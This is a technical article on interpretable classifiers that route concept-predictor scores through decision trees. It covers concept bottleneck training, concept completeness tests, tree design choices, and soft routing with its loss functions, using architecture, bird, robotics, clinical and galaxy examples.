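# Differentiable decision trees over learned concepts

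## What a decision tree over named concepts is, and what it promises

A decision tree over named concepts is a classifier with two parts. The first is a neural network called the *concept predictor*, which takes an input, usually a photograph or a medical scan, and scores it for each of a short list of *concepts*. These are properties with ordinary names, such as "pointed arch" or "striped chest". The second part is a decision tree that turns the scores into a label. Researchers build classifiers this way because each label comes with a short chain of questions and answers that a person can read and check, which an ordinary image network's labels do not. Such a classifier is "differentiable" when its output changes smoothly with its internal numbers, so that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can adjust them.

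A decision tree arranges questions in a branching order. Each question sits at a *node*, and the node where every input starts is the *root*. Each answer is a *branch*, which leads either to another node or to a *leaf*, and a leaf holds a label. The *decision path* of an input is the sequence of questions and answers from the root to its leaf. Here is a small tree for photographs of historic facades:

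- Does the facade have a horseshoe arch, one whose curve narrows again towards the base? If so, the style is Hispanic-Muslim.
- If not, does it have a pointed arch? If so, the style is Gothic.
- If not, does it have a solomonic column, one with a shaft like a corkscrew? If so, the style is Baroque.
- If not, the style is Renaissance.

The styles and elements come from MonuMAI, a citizen-science collection from southern Spain published by DaSCI, the Andalusian data-science institute. According to DaSCI's web page *MonuMAI-Open Data*, three experts annotated 1,514 facade photographs and marked 6,650 examples of fifteen architectural elements. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (2021) links each element to the style or styles it typifies, and it links the horseshoe arch, the pointed arch and the solomonic column to one style each.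 Renaissance buildings have typical elements too, such as the triangular pediment, but no node in this tree tests for them. The tree labels a facade Renaissance when it finds none of these three elements, so it would give the same label to a building in none of the styles if that building also lacked them.

Even with perfect answers at every node, the tree mislabels many facades. The description accompanying DaSCI's *MonuMAI dataset* lists 297 solomonic columns and 516 Baroque facades. Even if each column stood on a different Baroque facade, 219 Baroque facades would have none and would end at a wrong leaf. That caps the tree's accuracy on the collection at about 86 percent, and the real figure is probably lower because such columns tend to come in pairs. Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues also note in *Greybox XAI* (2022) that some monuments carry elements of several styles after centuries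 of rebuilding. This tree mislabels a Gothic facade with one horseshoe arch at the first node, whatever else is on the facade.

This is a *fixed tree*, meaning that its designer lays it out before training. Here the designer fixes everything: the depth, the question at each node and the label at each leaf. In some other designs, only the depth is fixed and the questions are learned during training.

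Each node above tests one concept. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) uses the same kind of node, comparing a single feature with a threshold. Other trees put a weighted sum at each node. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives every node its own small set of concepts and trains the weights, so a node might favour one branch when 0.7 times the horseshoe-arch score plus 0.4 times the lobed-arch score is high. A weighted sum can draw a finer distinction in one step, but a strong score on one concept can make up for a weak score on another, and the reader can no longer treat the node as a plain yes-or-no question.

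### The concept bottleneck

The two-part design is older than its current name, which comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They write the classifier as $f(g(x))$, where the concept predictor $g$ maps an input $x$ to one score per concept, and the label predictor $f$ maps those scores to a label. Since $f$ receives only the scores, everything the model uses about the input has to pass through the concepts, hence "bottleneck". Training requires examples with both a true label $y$ and true concept values $c$.

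Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In *independent training*, the label predictor learns from the true concepts, and the concept predictor learns separately:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the training examples and $j$ over the concepts; $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels and $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of concept $j$. *Sequential training* finds $\hat g$ in the same way, freezes it, and fits the label predictor to its output instead of to the truth:

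$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

*Joint training* fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong concept relative to a wrong label. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, concept errors stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training.

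Koh and colleagues tried all of these on CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs with 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The errors on test photographs were:

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint ($\lambda=0.01$) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (by probes fitted afterwards) |

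Joint training closes most of the gap to the ordinary network because the label loss can change the concept scores to serve the label better. The low concept error in the table does not establish that the scores still mean the same thing afterwards. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning, but its label predictor learns from clean concept values and then has to work with noisy ones. The paper treats sequential training as the compromise. However, independent and sequential training produce the same concept predictor, so any difference in what the concepts mean must come from how the label predictor uses the scores.

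The choice is simpler for the monument tree because its label part has nothing left to learn. Independent and sequential training both amount to training the concept predictor on architectural elements and attaching the tree. Joint training is still an alternative, because errors in the predicted style can propagate back through the tree and change what the concept predictor detects. This requires soft routing, which sends an input down every branch with some probability, because a hard yes-or-no split provides no useful gradient.

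A score of 0.8 for "pointed arch" is a *soft concept*, and rounding it to "yes" gives a *hard concept*. The choice affects accuracy. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models predicted the label from raw scores, which had not been squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. When the label part of a joint model used the squeezed scores instead, its species error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. A tree that tests one named concept per node needs either a yes or no, or a probability of yes. Rounding discards the difference between a clear pointed arch and a doubtful one. Soft scores keep it, but they can carry information about the label that the true concepts lack, a problem known as leakage.

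### Why a tree for the last step

The bottleneck design does not require a tree. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for the birds and a small three-layer network for knee X-rays. The linear layer has 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of 112 concepts with 200 species, and the two-layer network that Schwartz and colleagues use as a baseline on the same data has about 60,000 parameters. A person can read every concept score in such a model but has no practical way to follow how the scores combine to predict a species.

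A tree with eight levels of questions has up to 256 leaves, enough for 200 species. The whole tree is large, but each path through it has at most eight questions. If each input follows exactly one branch at each node, the concepts off its path have no effect on its label. In a linear layer, unrelated concepts can affect the label. Wang and Paschke describe bottleneck models that may classify cats partly by "body paint" and "doors", vehicle concepts whose scores happen to correlate with the right answer. The concept scores in these models come from a pretrained network that compares images with phrases. A tree also handles exceptions more naturally, because a concept can count for one label on one branch and for another label elsewhere, whereas in a linear layer each concept adds the same amount to a class whatever the other concepts are.

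This argument is weaker when there are few classes. Bennetot and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear layer with probabilities as output, to the true architectural elements in MonuMAI and reached 97.65 percent accuracy. The small tree's ceiling is 86 percent, though much of the gap must come from the regression using fifteen elements where the tree uses three. With fifteen elements and four styles, the regression has sixty weights. Bennetot and colleagues call such a model *simulatable* if it is small enough for a person to work through all of it by hand. At sixty weights, it is hard to argue that a tree is much easier to follow.

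With 200 classes, the tree is easier to follow but less accurate. Schwartz and colleagues grew a tree of depth eight on hard CUB concepts and let it defer some photographs to an unrestricted image network. Together, the tree and the network matched the accuracy of the soft bottleneck model. The tree labelled 57 percent of the photographs, and the network labelled the other 43 percent without providing a readable path.

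### Trees fitted to a network afterwards

A tree over concepts can also describe another classifier, and the two uses are easy to confuse because the diagrams look alike. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, started from ResNet50, a standard image network, and retrained only its last layer to sort pictures of flowers, dogs, cars and people. They then trained separate linear classifiers, or *probes*, to detect concepts from the network's hidden-layer activations, and discarded every probe that was less than 75 percent accurate. Finally, they trained an ordinary decision tree on the probes' outputs to predict ResNet50's predictions rather than the true labels.

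The resulting tree has a depth of five and is easy to read. It labels a picture a car if it contains a wheel, and a person if it contains an eyebrow but no wheel. The tree's *fidelity*, the share of pictures on which it gives the same label as ResNet50, is 91 percent. On the other 9 percent, the tree gives a reason for a label that the network did not give. Even perfect fidelity would not show that ResNet50 relies on wheels. Cars have wheels, so a network that recognised cars by their windscreens would agree with the tree just as often.

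Koh and colleagues raise the related objection that even where a probe finds "wheel" in a network's activity, nobody knows how to change that one concept inside the network and see whether the label changes too. When the tree is the classifier, this test is easy, because we can change an answer and see what happens to the label. Probes are also less accurate than trained concept predictors, as the last row of the bird table shows.

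### Two promises

Showing someone a decision path implies that the path determines the prediction and that each question on it tests for the concept it names. These two claims depend on different parts of the model, so each needs its own evidence.

Schwartz and colleagues call an explanation *sufficient* when any two inputs with the same explanation get the same label. With hard concepts, the path through the monument tree meets this condition by construction. Every facade with the answers no, no, yes is labeled Baroque, and the rest of the photograph can affect the label only by changing an answer. Soft routing can break the condition. Wang and Paschke cite a 2024 model by Rodríguez and colleagues in which all leaves contribute to each prediction, so the most likely path is only part of the reason for the label.

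The claim about names concerns the concept predictor, and no property of the tree can guarantee it. Suppose a Baroque facade has a broken pediment, which is also typically Baroque, but none of the arches or columns that the tree tests for. With correct answers, the tree wrongly labels it Renaissance. But if the score called "solomonic column" responds to broken pediments, the answers are no, no, yes, and the tree correctly labels the facade Baroque. The path determines the prediction as promised, since a no to the third question would have changed the label, but the third answer is false because the building has no solomonic column.

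The mistake also improves style accuracy. At least 219 Baroque facades in MonuMAI have no solomonic column, and the tree misclassifies all of them when the concept predictions are correct. Joint training on the style labels therefore rewards a "solomonic column" score that responds to something else, and only the concept loss counteracts this.

The obvious check is to compare predicted concepts with true ones on photographs outside the training set. Koh and colleagues recommend this but warn that a test set can share the training set's accidental correlations. To show the effect, they pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. Concept errors came to about 7 percent, roughly double those on the original photographs, and the joint model got the species wrong 48 percent of the time, compared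 with 63 percent for an ordinary network.

CUB has another weakness as a test of whether learned concepts match their names. Koh and colleagues cleaned its noisy attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species have the same concept values. A network could therefore predict the concepts perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without detecting attributes such as wing colour in the photograph.

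Concept names may matter most to users when the model's label is wrong. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 705 participants in all, of bottleneck models with six concepts and a linear last step. In the first study, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Those who saw only the model's label were right 81 percent of the time, and those who also saw its concepts were right 83 percent of the time, which is not a significant difference. On the emails that the model got wrong, participants were right 55 percent of the time without the concepts and 68 percent with them, a difference that is just significant. This is some evidence that seeing the concepts helps people reject a wrong label. But checking the concepts would mislead people in the case of the Baroque facade above, because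 someone who looks for the twisted column and finds none has good reason to reject a correct label.

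## Choosing the concepts and laying out the tree

A builder has to decide which concepts the nodes can test and how much of the tree to set before training. Both decisions limit the classifier's accuracy, however good its neural network is. The builder can estimate much of that limit from a table of true concept values and labels, without training a network on images.

### Where the concepts come from

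Work in this area often uses three image collections with human-annotated concepts. MonuMAI has fifteen architectural elements for four styles. PASCAL-Part, a set of everyday photographs with the parts of each object marked, has more than forty parts for twenty kinds of object. CUB has 312 attributes for 200 bird species, which researchers usually cut to 112. Even a long list can lack the concepts needed to tell some classes apart. Cats and dogs, for example, are both PASCAL-Part classes and have nearly the same parts, so a tree that only tests for the presence of parts will struggle to separate them.

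It also matters whether a concept label describes the individual image or the whole class. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single crowd worker annotated each CUB photograph, marking every attribute as present or absent and rating how certain the answer was. Koh and colleagues replaced these answers with their majority vote for each species, then dropped the attributes that were left with too few species, reducing the number of attributes from 312 to 112. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82 percent of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers rated "definitely" raises this to about 84 percent, so doubtful answers explain little of the gap. Some attributes are hidden in some photographs, and the majority vote also erases differences within a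 species. If only the males have a red throat and most photographs show males, every female is labeled as having a red throat too.

In medicine, concepts can also come from the written lists of signs that clinicians already use. *MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026) uses five criteria for each of three kinds of image. For breast ultrasound, these are the lesion's shape, margin, orientation and internal echo pattern, and the acoustic features behind it. Clinicians have good reason to care about these concepts, but the lists don't provide labels for individual images. MedCORE's training objective rewards correct diagnoses and visual features that match each criterion's text description. It has no term that compares the model's score for "margin" with a doctor's reading of the margin in the same image. The model also combines the criteria in a weighted sum, so it has no decision path.

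Many written criteria are matters of degree, so a tree needs cut-offs for them. *GlaKG* (2026) encodes eleven rules for diagnosing glaucoma, each with a measurement, a comparison, a threshold and a strength from one to three. One rule applies when the cup-to-disc ratio (the size of the hollow in the optic nerve head relative to the whole head) is at least 0.7, and another applies when it is below 0.4. Because some rules exclude each other, as these two do, at most eight of the eleven can apply to one eye. *GlaKG* adds up the strengths of the rules that apply, but a tree could use the same thresholds in its questions.

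### Testing the set before training

A concept set is *complete* if the true values of its concepts are enough to tell the classes apart. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that bottleneck models assume something close to this without testing it. They assume that the concepts are a *sufficient statistic* for the label, meaning that once we know the concepts $c$, the image $x$ gives no further information about the label $y$:

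$$p(y\mid x,c)=p(y\mid c)$$

Completeness asks for slightly more, because the concepts must also settle which label is right.

The test needs a table with one row per example, holding its true yes-or-no concept values and its label. Group the rows that have identical concept values. Any classifier that receives only the concepts has to give every row in a group the same label, so the best it can do is choose the group's most common label. Its accuracy on the table is therefore at most

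$$A_{\max}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\max_{y}\,n(v,y)$$

where $N$ is the number of rows, $v$ runs over the combinations of concept values that occur, and $n(v,y)$ counts the rows with combination $v$ and label $y$.

Suppose we annotate 100 imaginary facades, 25 in each of the four MonuMAI styles, for only horseshoe arches and pointed arches. Every Hispanic-Muslim facade has a horseshoe arch and no pointed arch, every Gothic facade has the reverse, and the Baroque and Renaissance facades have neither. The 50 Baroque and Renaissance facades therefore have identical annotations, and a tree of any depth sends them all to the same leaf. That leaf can classify only 25 of them correctly, so $A_{\max}$ is 75 percent. Now suppose we add the concept "solomonic column", which 15 of the Baroque facades and none of the others have. Those 15 get their own leaf, and $A_{\max}$ rises to 90 percent. The other ten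 Baroque facades still share a leaf with the Renaissance ones. The builder can check which classes share a group like this to find where another concept is needed.

The same sum gives the ceiling for a particular tree if $v$ runs over its leaves instead. If the designer has already chosen the leaf labels, we count the rows at each leaf that match its label.

This test becomes useless when there are many concepts. With 112 yes-or-no attributes and 11,788 photographs, nearly every photograph could have its own combination, and $A_{\max}$ would be close to 100 percent even if the attributes were random. The builder then has to fit a simple classifier to the true concepts of some examples and test it on the rest. Bennetot and colleagues ran this kind of check with logistic regression on the true MonuMAI elements, and the 97.65 percent accuracy suggests that the fifteen elements are nearly complete.

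How well CUB's attributes identify a species depends on whether they are labeled per species or per image. With species-level labels, the attributes work as a key for looking up the species. With per-image labels, Saralajew and colleagues tried logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted trees, and the best of them identified the species 37.5 percent of the time. The per-image result is the relevant one for a tree whose questions should describe the photograph. Higher accuracy may be possible, because the workers who labeled the images made mistakes, a photograph can show more than a yes or no records, and the classifiers may have had too few examples, with about 59 photographs per species. Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as the middle of a plausible range. Even so, it is far below the 70 percent or more that bottleneck models commonly reach on CUB, and the extra accuracy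 must come from something other than the recorded attributes.

Some newer measures don't need true concept labels, but they measure different things. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scores a concept set by how selectively a pretrained vision-language model, which compares images with phrases, activates the concepts for each class. The score depends on how the model interprets the phrases, which may be wrong. *ReCBM* (2026) searches a trained model for a small set of concepts that preserves the model's full accuracy on both concepts and labels. This is useful for shortening an explanation, but a set can preserve accuracy because the concept scores carry extra information about the label, even if the true concepts would not separate the classes.

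### How much of the tree to fix

The number of classes sets a minimum depth. Each yes-or-no question at most doubles the number of leaves, so a tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ of them, and $n$ classes need

$$d\ge\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$$

The tree needs a depth of two for four styles and five for PASCAL's twenty classes. It needs a depth of eight for 200 bird species, because seven levels give only $2^7=128$ leaves.

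This is the minimum for a tree that splits the classes evenly. The monument tree has a depth of three because each question separates one style from the rest, and a tree of the same shape for 200 species would have 199 questions on its longest path. A class can also need several leaves, for example when male and female birds look different. Extra depth makes mistakes more likely because any question on the path can be answered wrongly. Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model had an average concept error of 3.4 percent. If each answer were wrong at that rate and errors were independent, a path of four questions would be entirely correct 87 percent of the time and a path of eight 76 percent of the time.

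Once the depth is set, the builder can leave the rest of the tree to training or fix more of it:

| The designer fixes | Training determines | What a reader knows before training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the depth | The weights and threshold at every node, and the leaf labels | How many questions a path has |
| The class hierarchy and the concepts at each node | How much each concept counts at its node | Which classes each node separates, and which concepts it can use |
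| Every question and every leaf label | Only the concept predictor | The whole decision rule |

Fixing only the tree's depth leaves the most parameters to learn. Wang and Paschke describe Rodríguez and colleagues' 2024 model as a tree of this kind, in which every node receives all the concepts. In a depth-four tree over the fifteen MonuMAI elements, each of the fifteen nodes has fifteen weights and a threshold, and each of the sixteen leaves has a score for each of the four styles. The total is 304 parameters, about five times the sixty weights in the logistic regression that the tree would replace. After training, the reader has to work out what each node tests, which may be a mixture of concepts that has no ordinary name.

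Fixing the class hierarchy determines which classes each node separates. In Wang and Paschke's tree for ten classes of everyday images, one node separates animals from vehicles, and it can use only the concepts assigned to it. Training sets the concept weights, the sharpness of each split, and a correction for each class. A node's name, such as "Animal", describes the classes below a branch rather than the node's test, which compares weighted sums of concepts such as "fur texture" and "facial markings".

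Restricting the concepts at each node reduces accuracy more than the hierarchy does. When Wang and Paschke kept the tree but let its nodes use the full image representation, it identified 72.1 percent of CUB birds, compared with 72.4 percent for an ordinary linear classifier. When the nodes used only the named concepts, accuracy fell to 65.8 percent. They also found that deeper trees do worse when the total number of concepts stays the same, since each node then gets fewer concepts.

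Fixing every question and leaf label lets an expert object to a question before anyone trains the model, and lets the builder compute the ceiling leaf by leaf. But the tree cannot adapt. If the rule is wrong for some class, joint training can improve the labels only by changing what the concept scores respond to, as with the Baroque facades that have no solomonic column.

### Grouping the classes

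Wang and Paschke build a class hierarchy by grouping classes with similar image representations in a pretrained network, then merging the groups until one remains. In their tests, random hierarchies over the same classes did worse by 1.4 percentage points on the ten everyday classes, 3.9 on 101 kinds of human action and 5.4 on the birds. A hierarchy based on the weights of a trained classifier did slightly better than theirs on the birds, with 66.2 percent.

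These differences are modest, so accuracy is a weak guide to whether a hierarchy makes sense. A random hierarchy might put frogs and trucks on one side and cats and ships on the other. No everyday concept separates those groups, but a node with enough weights can learn to separate them.

### Fitting the questions to data

An alternative is to let a standard tree-fitting algorithm choose the questions. At each node, it tries every concept and keeps the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the label. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy

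$$H=-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the share of examples at the node with label $y$. The 100 imaginary facades start with an entropy of 2 bits. Asking about horseshoe arches separates 25 facades of a single style, with no uncertainty left, from 75 facades in three styles, with 1.58 bits. The weighted average is 1.19 bits, so the question removes 0.81. A concept that put two styles on each side would remove a full bit, and the algorithm would choose it first. It then repeats the procedure on each branch until the examples there share a label or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

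A tree fitted to true concept labels is finished before the concept predictor exists, so the builder can treat it as fully fixed. The builder should still read it, because the algorithm chooses whatever splits separate the collected examples, including splits that reflect quirks in how the examples were collected.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, fit their tree to learned concept scores instead. Their model looks at a camera image and chooses a robot arm's next skill, such as opening a microwave or pouring. Each of four tasks has between 11 and 21 concepts, such as "bread inside microwave", which a language model proposed and the researchers reviewed. The concept predictor learns from yes-or-no labels supplied by another model, with a small extra reward for scores that help predict the skill. The algorithm then fits a tree with a maximum depth of seven. For comparison, the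 researchers fitted a linear layer with few non-zero weights to the same scores. The measure is the percentage of a task completed before the first wrong choice, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Concepts | Tree, current image only | Tree, with previous step | Linear layer, with previous step | Average questions per path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits-Snacks | 17 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
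| Heat-Bread | 11 | 35.7 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 3.8 |
| Cola | 14 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 87.3 | 4.1 |
| Coffee | 21 | 22.6 | 37.1 | 18.2 | 5.8 |

The concept set for Heat-Bread is incomplete. The robot uses some skills more than once, and a single image may not show how far it has got through the task, so scenes with the same concept values can require different skills. Adding the concept scores from the previous step raised the tree's result by 49 points and the linear layer's by 50. The tree and the linear layer differed by only about five points, and the results of each varied by about four points between runs. The tree's lead on Coffee is larger, but its results there varied by 17 points. The stronger argument for the tree is that its paths are short, while the linear layer uses between 96 and 152 non-zero weights per task.

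Fitting to learned scores also means that the score needed for a "yes" varies between questions. One tree sends an image down the "cabinet door open" branch when that score exceeds 0.29, and another requires more than 0.578 for "bread inside microwave". A score of 0.3 is therefore a yes to the first question, while 0.55 is a no to the second. The thresholds depend on the scores the predictor tends to give, which a reader who sees only "yes" and "no" would not know.

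### Using the leaves as concepts

Cho, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tree of Concepts*, reverse the usual order by building the tree first and taking the concepts from it. They work with tables of clinical data and want a model they can keep updating as the patients change, without changing what its explanations mean. They fit a tree of depth at most four to the measurements of an initial group of patients and then freeze it. Each leaf becomes a concept defined by the threshold tests that lead to it, such as "over 60, with high blood pressure and no chest pain". A neural network learns to predict a patient's leaf from the same measurements, and a linear layer turns the predicted leaf probabilities into a diagnosis or a risk.

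This design needs no human concept labels, because running a patient through the frozen tree gives the correct leaf. Freezing the tree also helps in other ways. When Cho and colleagues refitted it for each new group of patients, agreement between the network's most likely leaf and the tree's leaf fell from 0.89 to 0.69. Predictions for earlier groups also got worse. On a heart-disease dataset, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.80 to 0.73. This area is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

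The gain in accuracy over other methods is small. For predicting deaths in intensive care across successive admission years, the model scored 0.78 on earlier periods and 0.82 on the current one, against 0.76 and 0.81 for XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of trees. All four scores have a standard error of 0.02. The heart-disease result also involves very few concepts, because the stated settings require at least 50 patients per leaf and a tree trained on 180 patients can therefore have at most three leaves.

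The network's top leaf matches the tree's leaf for 81 to 91 percent of patients, depending on the dataset. For the rest, the model's top concept is a rule that the patient does not satisfy, so a 50-year-old could get an explanation that begins "over 60". The frozen tree defines the concepts used in explanations, but the top concept is true of the patient only when the network predicts the correct leaf. The tree also does not decide the label, which comes from the linear layer and can depend on the probabilities of several leaves.

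### Taking the tree from an expert protocol

Experts sometimes already have a tree. The best-developed example for images is Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers describe the shapes of galaxies by answering questions in a fixed branching order. The version in *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013), which covers 304,122 galaxies, has 11 questions and 37 possible answers. The first question is whether the image shows a smooth galaxy, a galaxy with features or a disk, or a star or image fault. Later questions cover details such as whether there is a central bulge. According to *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (2015), between 40 and 50 people classified each image, so each answer comes with the share of votes it received.

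The questions make good concepts because their designers limited them to what a person can see. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) explains that the first question contrasts "smooth" with "featured" galaxies, rather than using the astronomers' categories "elliptical" and "disk", so that people without training in astrophysics can answer it. The designers also revised the tree between surveys when the data or experience suggested clearer questions.

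Zoobot, a neural network trained on the volunteers' answers, is probably the closest large-scale match to a classifier with a fully fixed expert tree. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) reports that Zoobot learns to answer ten of the eleven questions in a later version of the tree. The question about rare features is left out because volunteers can give it several answers. However, the protocol describes a galaxy without assigning it to a class, so someone still has to choose the leaf labels. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) derives classes from the tree for an experiment. Treating each path through the eleven questions as a class would give 1,265 classes, because many later questions appear on several branches. The paper instead uses a tree pruned by hand, with classes such as "edge-on disk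 galaxy, with central bulge". Combining that pruned tree with a network that answers its questions would give a fully fixed tree over learned concepts.

Clinical guidelines raise the same problem of repeated questions. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses a language model to split a guideline into single conditions, with each numerical threshold kept separate, and to connect them by rules that lead to a diagnosis or a next step. It then merges nodes with the same clinical meaning, so the result is a graph where several routes can lead to one node. To get a strict tree, a builder has to copy each shared node onto every route that reaches it. Other expert knowledge has no order. *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (2024) writes the rules as one logical expression over the concepts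 and the label, and estimates the concept probabilities given that the expression is true. This keeps the predictions consistent with the experts' rules but gives the reader no decision path to follow.

A branching protocol also leaves gaps in the concept labels. *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), which covers 48,000 galaxies from the CANDELS survey, notes that volunteers are asked about spiral arms only after certain earlier answers. A volunteer who calls a galaxy smooth is never asked, so a missing answer does not mean "no spiral arms". If the builder trains the concept predictor only on the recorded answers, its spiral-arm score is reliable at most for galaxies that look featured. This does no harm under hard routing as long as the earlier answers are right, because smooth galaxies never reach the spiral-arm node. Under soft routing, every galaxy reaches every node with some probability, so the unreliable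 scores for smooth galaxies affect the result.

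## Training the tree and the concept predictors by gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts each number in a model according to the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss rises or falls when that number changes slightly. Hard routing makes the slope zero almost everywhere. Suppose a facade has a pointed-arch score of 0.8 and the node sends every score above 0.5 down the "yes" branch. Changing the score to 0.79 or 0.81 leaves the facade at the same leaf with the same label, so the slope is zero. The label changes only at 0.5, where it jumps and the slope is undefined. If the label is wrong, the slope therefore doesn't indicate which answer to change.

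If the tree is fully fixed and the concept predictor is trained independently, the tree can use hard routing, because no label error has to pass back through it. Soft routing is needed when gradient descent has to learn the questions or the leaf labels, or when label errors should also train the concept predictor.

### Soft routing

The formulation that concept trees have inherited comes from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Their trees took pixels and other raw features as input, but the equations are the same when the input is a list of concept scores $c$. Node $i$ has a weight for each score, collected in $w_i$, and an offset $b_i$. It sends the input down its "yes" branch with probability

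$$r_i=\sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i\cdot c+b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and down its "no" branch with probability $1-r_i$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. The probability of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the answers along its path:

$$P_\ell=\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{yes}(\ell)} r_i\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{no}(\ell)}(1-r_i)$$

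Here $\text{yes}(\ell)$ and $\text{no}(\ell)$ are the nodes where the path to $\ell$ takes the "yes" and the "no" branch. Each leaf holds one probability per class, which training adjusts through free parameters $\phi$:

$$Q^\ell_k=\frac{e^{\phi^\ell_k}}{\sum_{k'}e^{\phi^\ell_{k'}}}$$

These leaf probabilities are the same for every input. Only the routing depends on the photograph.

In the monument tree each node tests one concept, so the concept score itself can serve as $r_i$ and there are no node weights to learn. Take a facade that scores 0.1 for a horseshoe arch, 0.8 for a pointed arch and 0.3 for a solomonic column:

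| Style | Answers on the path | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic-Muslim | yes | 0.10 |
| Gothic | no, yes | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Baroque | no, no, yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 |
| Renaissance | no, no, no | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126 |

The tree predicts Gothic, and all four numbers now change smoothly when any score on their path changes.

Researchers use two different losses for such trees. Hehn and Hamprecht (2017), in *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees*, maximise the log of the probability that the whole tree gives to the true label $y$, which is the same as minimising

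$$L_{\text{tree}}=-\log\sum_\ell P_\ell\,Q^\ell_y$$

Frosst and Hinton describe a loss that compares each leaf with the true label separately and then weights the results by the path probabilities:

$$L_{\text{leaf}}=-\sum_\ell P_\ell\,\log Q^\ell_y$$

(The formula they print has a second logarithm around the whole sum. That cannot be right, because the sum inside it is never positive, but their description in words is clear.)

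For a fixed tree, the choice between the two losses matters a lot. A fixed leaf gives its own style probability 1 and every other style 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A Gothic facade would therefore have infinite loss under $L_{\text{leaf}}$, because soft routing always sends some probability to other leaves. Its loss under $L_{\text{tree}}$ is finite, at $-\log 0.72\approx0.33$. If the designer softens the leaves, so that each gives its own style 0.97 and each other style 0.01, both losses are finite, at 0.35 for $L_{\text{tree}}$ and 1.31 for $L_{\text{leaf}}$. $L_{\text{leaf}}$ is much larger because it averages the losses of the individual leaves, and the wrong leaves, which have high losses, received 28 percent of the probability.

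### The penalty for unbalanced branches

Frosst and Hinton found that training tended to stall when some node sent almost every input down the same branch. The sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends, so such a node has almost no gradient and stays as it is. They added a penalty based on the average share of its inputs that a node sends to "yes":

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_x P_i(x)\,r_i(x)}{\sum_x P_i(x)},\qquad C=-\kappa\sum_i 2^{-d_i}\Big[\tfrac12\log\alpha_i+\tfrac12\log(1-\alpha_i)\Big]$$

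Here $P_i(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ reaches node $i$, $d_i$ is the node's depth and $\kappa$ sets the penalty's strength. The negated bracket is smallest at an even split, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.20 at a 90–10 split and 2.31 at 99–1. The factor $2^{-d_i}$ weakens the penalty at deeper nodes, which may have only two classes of unequal size to separate and so should not split their inputs evenly. Because few inputs in each training batch reach these nodes, Frosst and Hinton also averaged $\alpha_i$ over more batches there. Both adjustments improved accuracy on new examples.

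The penalty suits a tree that learns its own tests, but it can make the concept predictors less accurate when the tests are fixed. Of the 100 imaginary facades from the previous section, 25 have a horseshoe arch, so a perfect concept predictor gives $\alpha=0.25$ at the root, but the penalty would be lower at 0.5. A node with free weights can reach 0.5 by learning a different test. If the node can only test for horseshoe arches, it reaches 0.5 when the concept predictor starts predicting them on facades that have none, and under joint training the penalty pushes the predictor toward this error. It is therefore better to omit the penalty when the tree is fixed.

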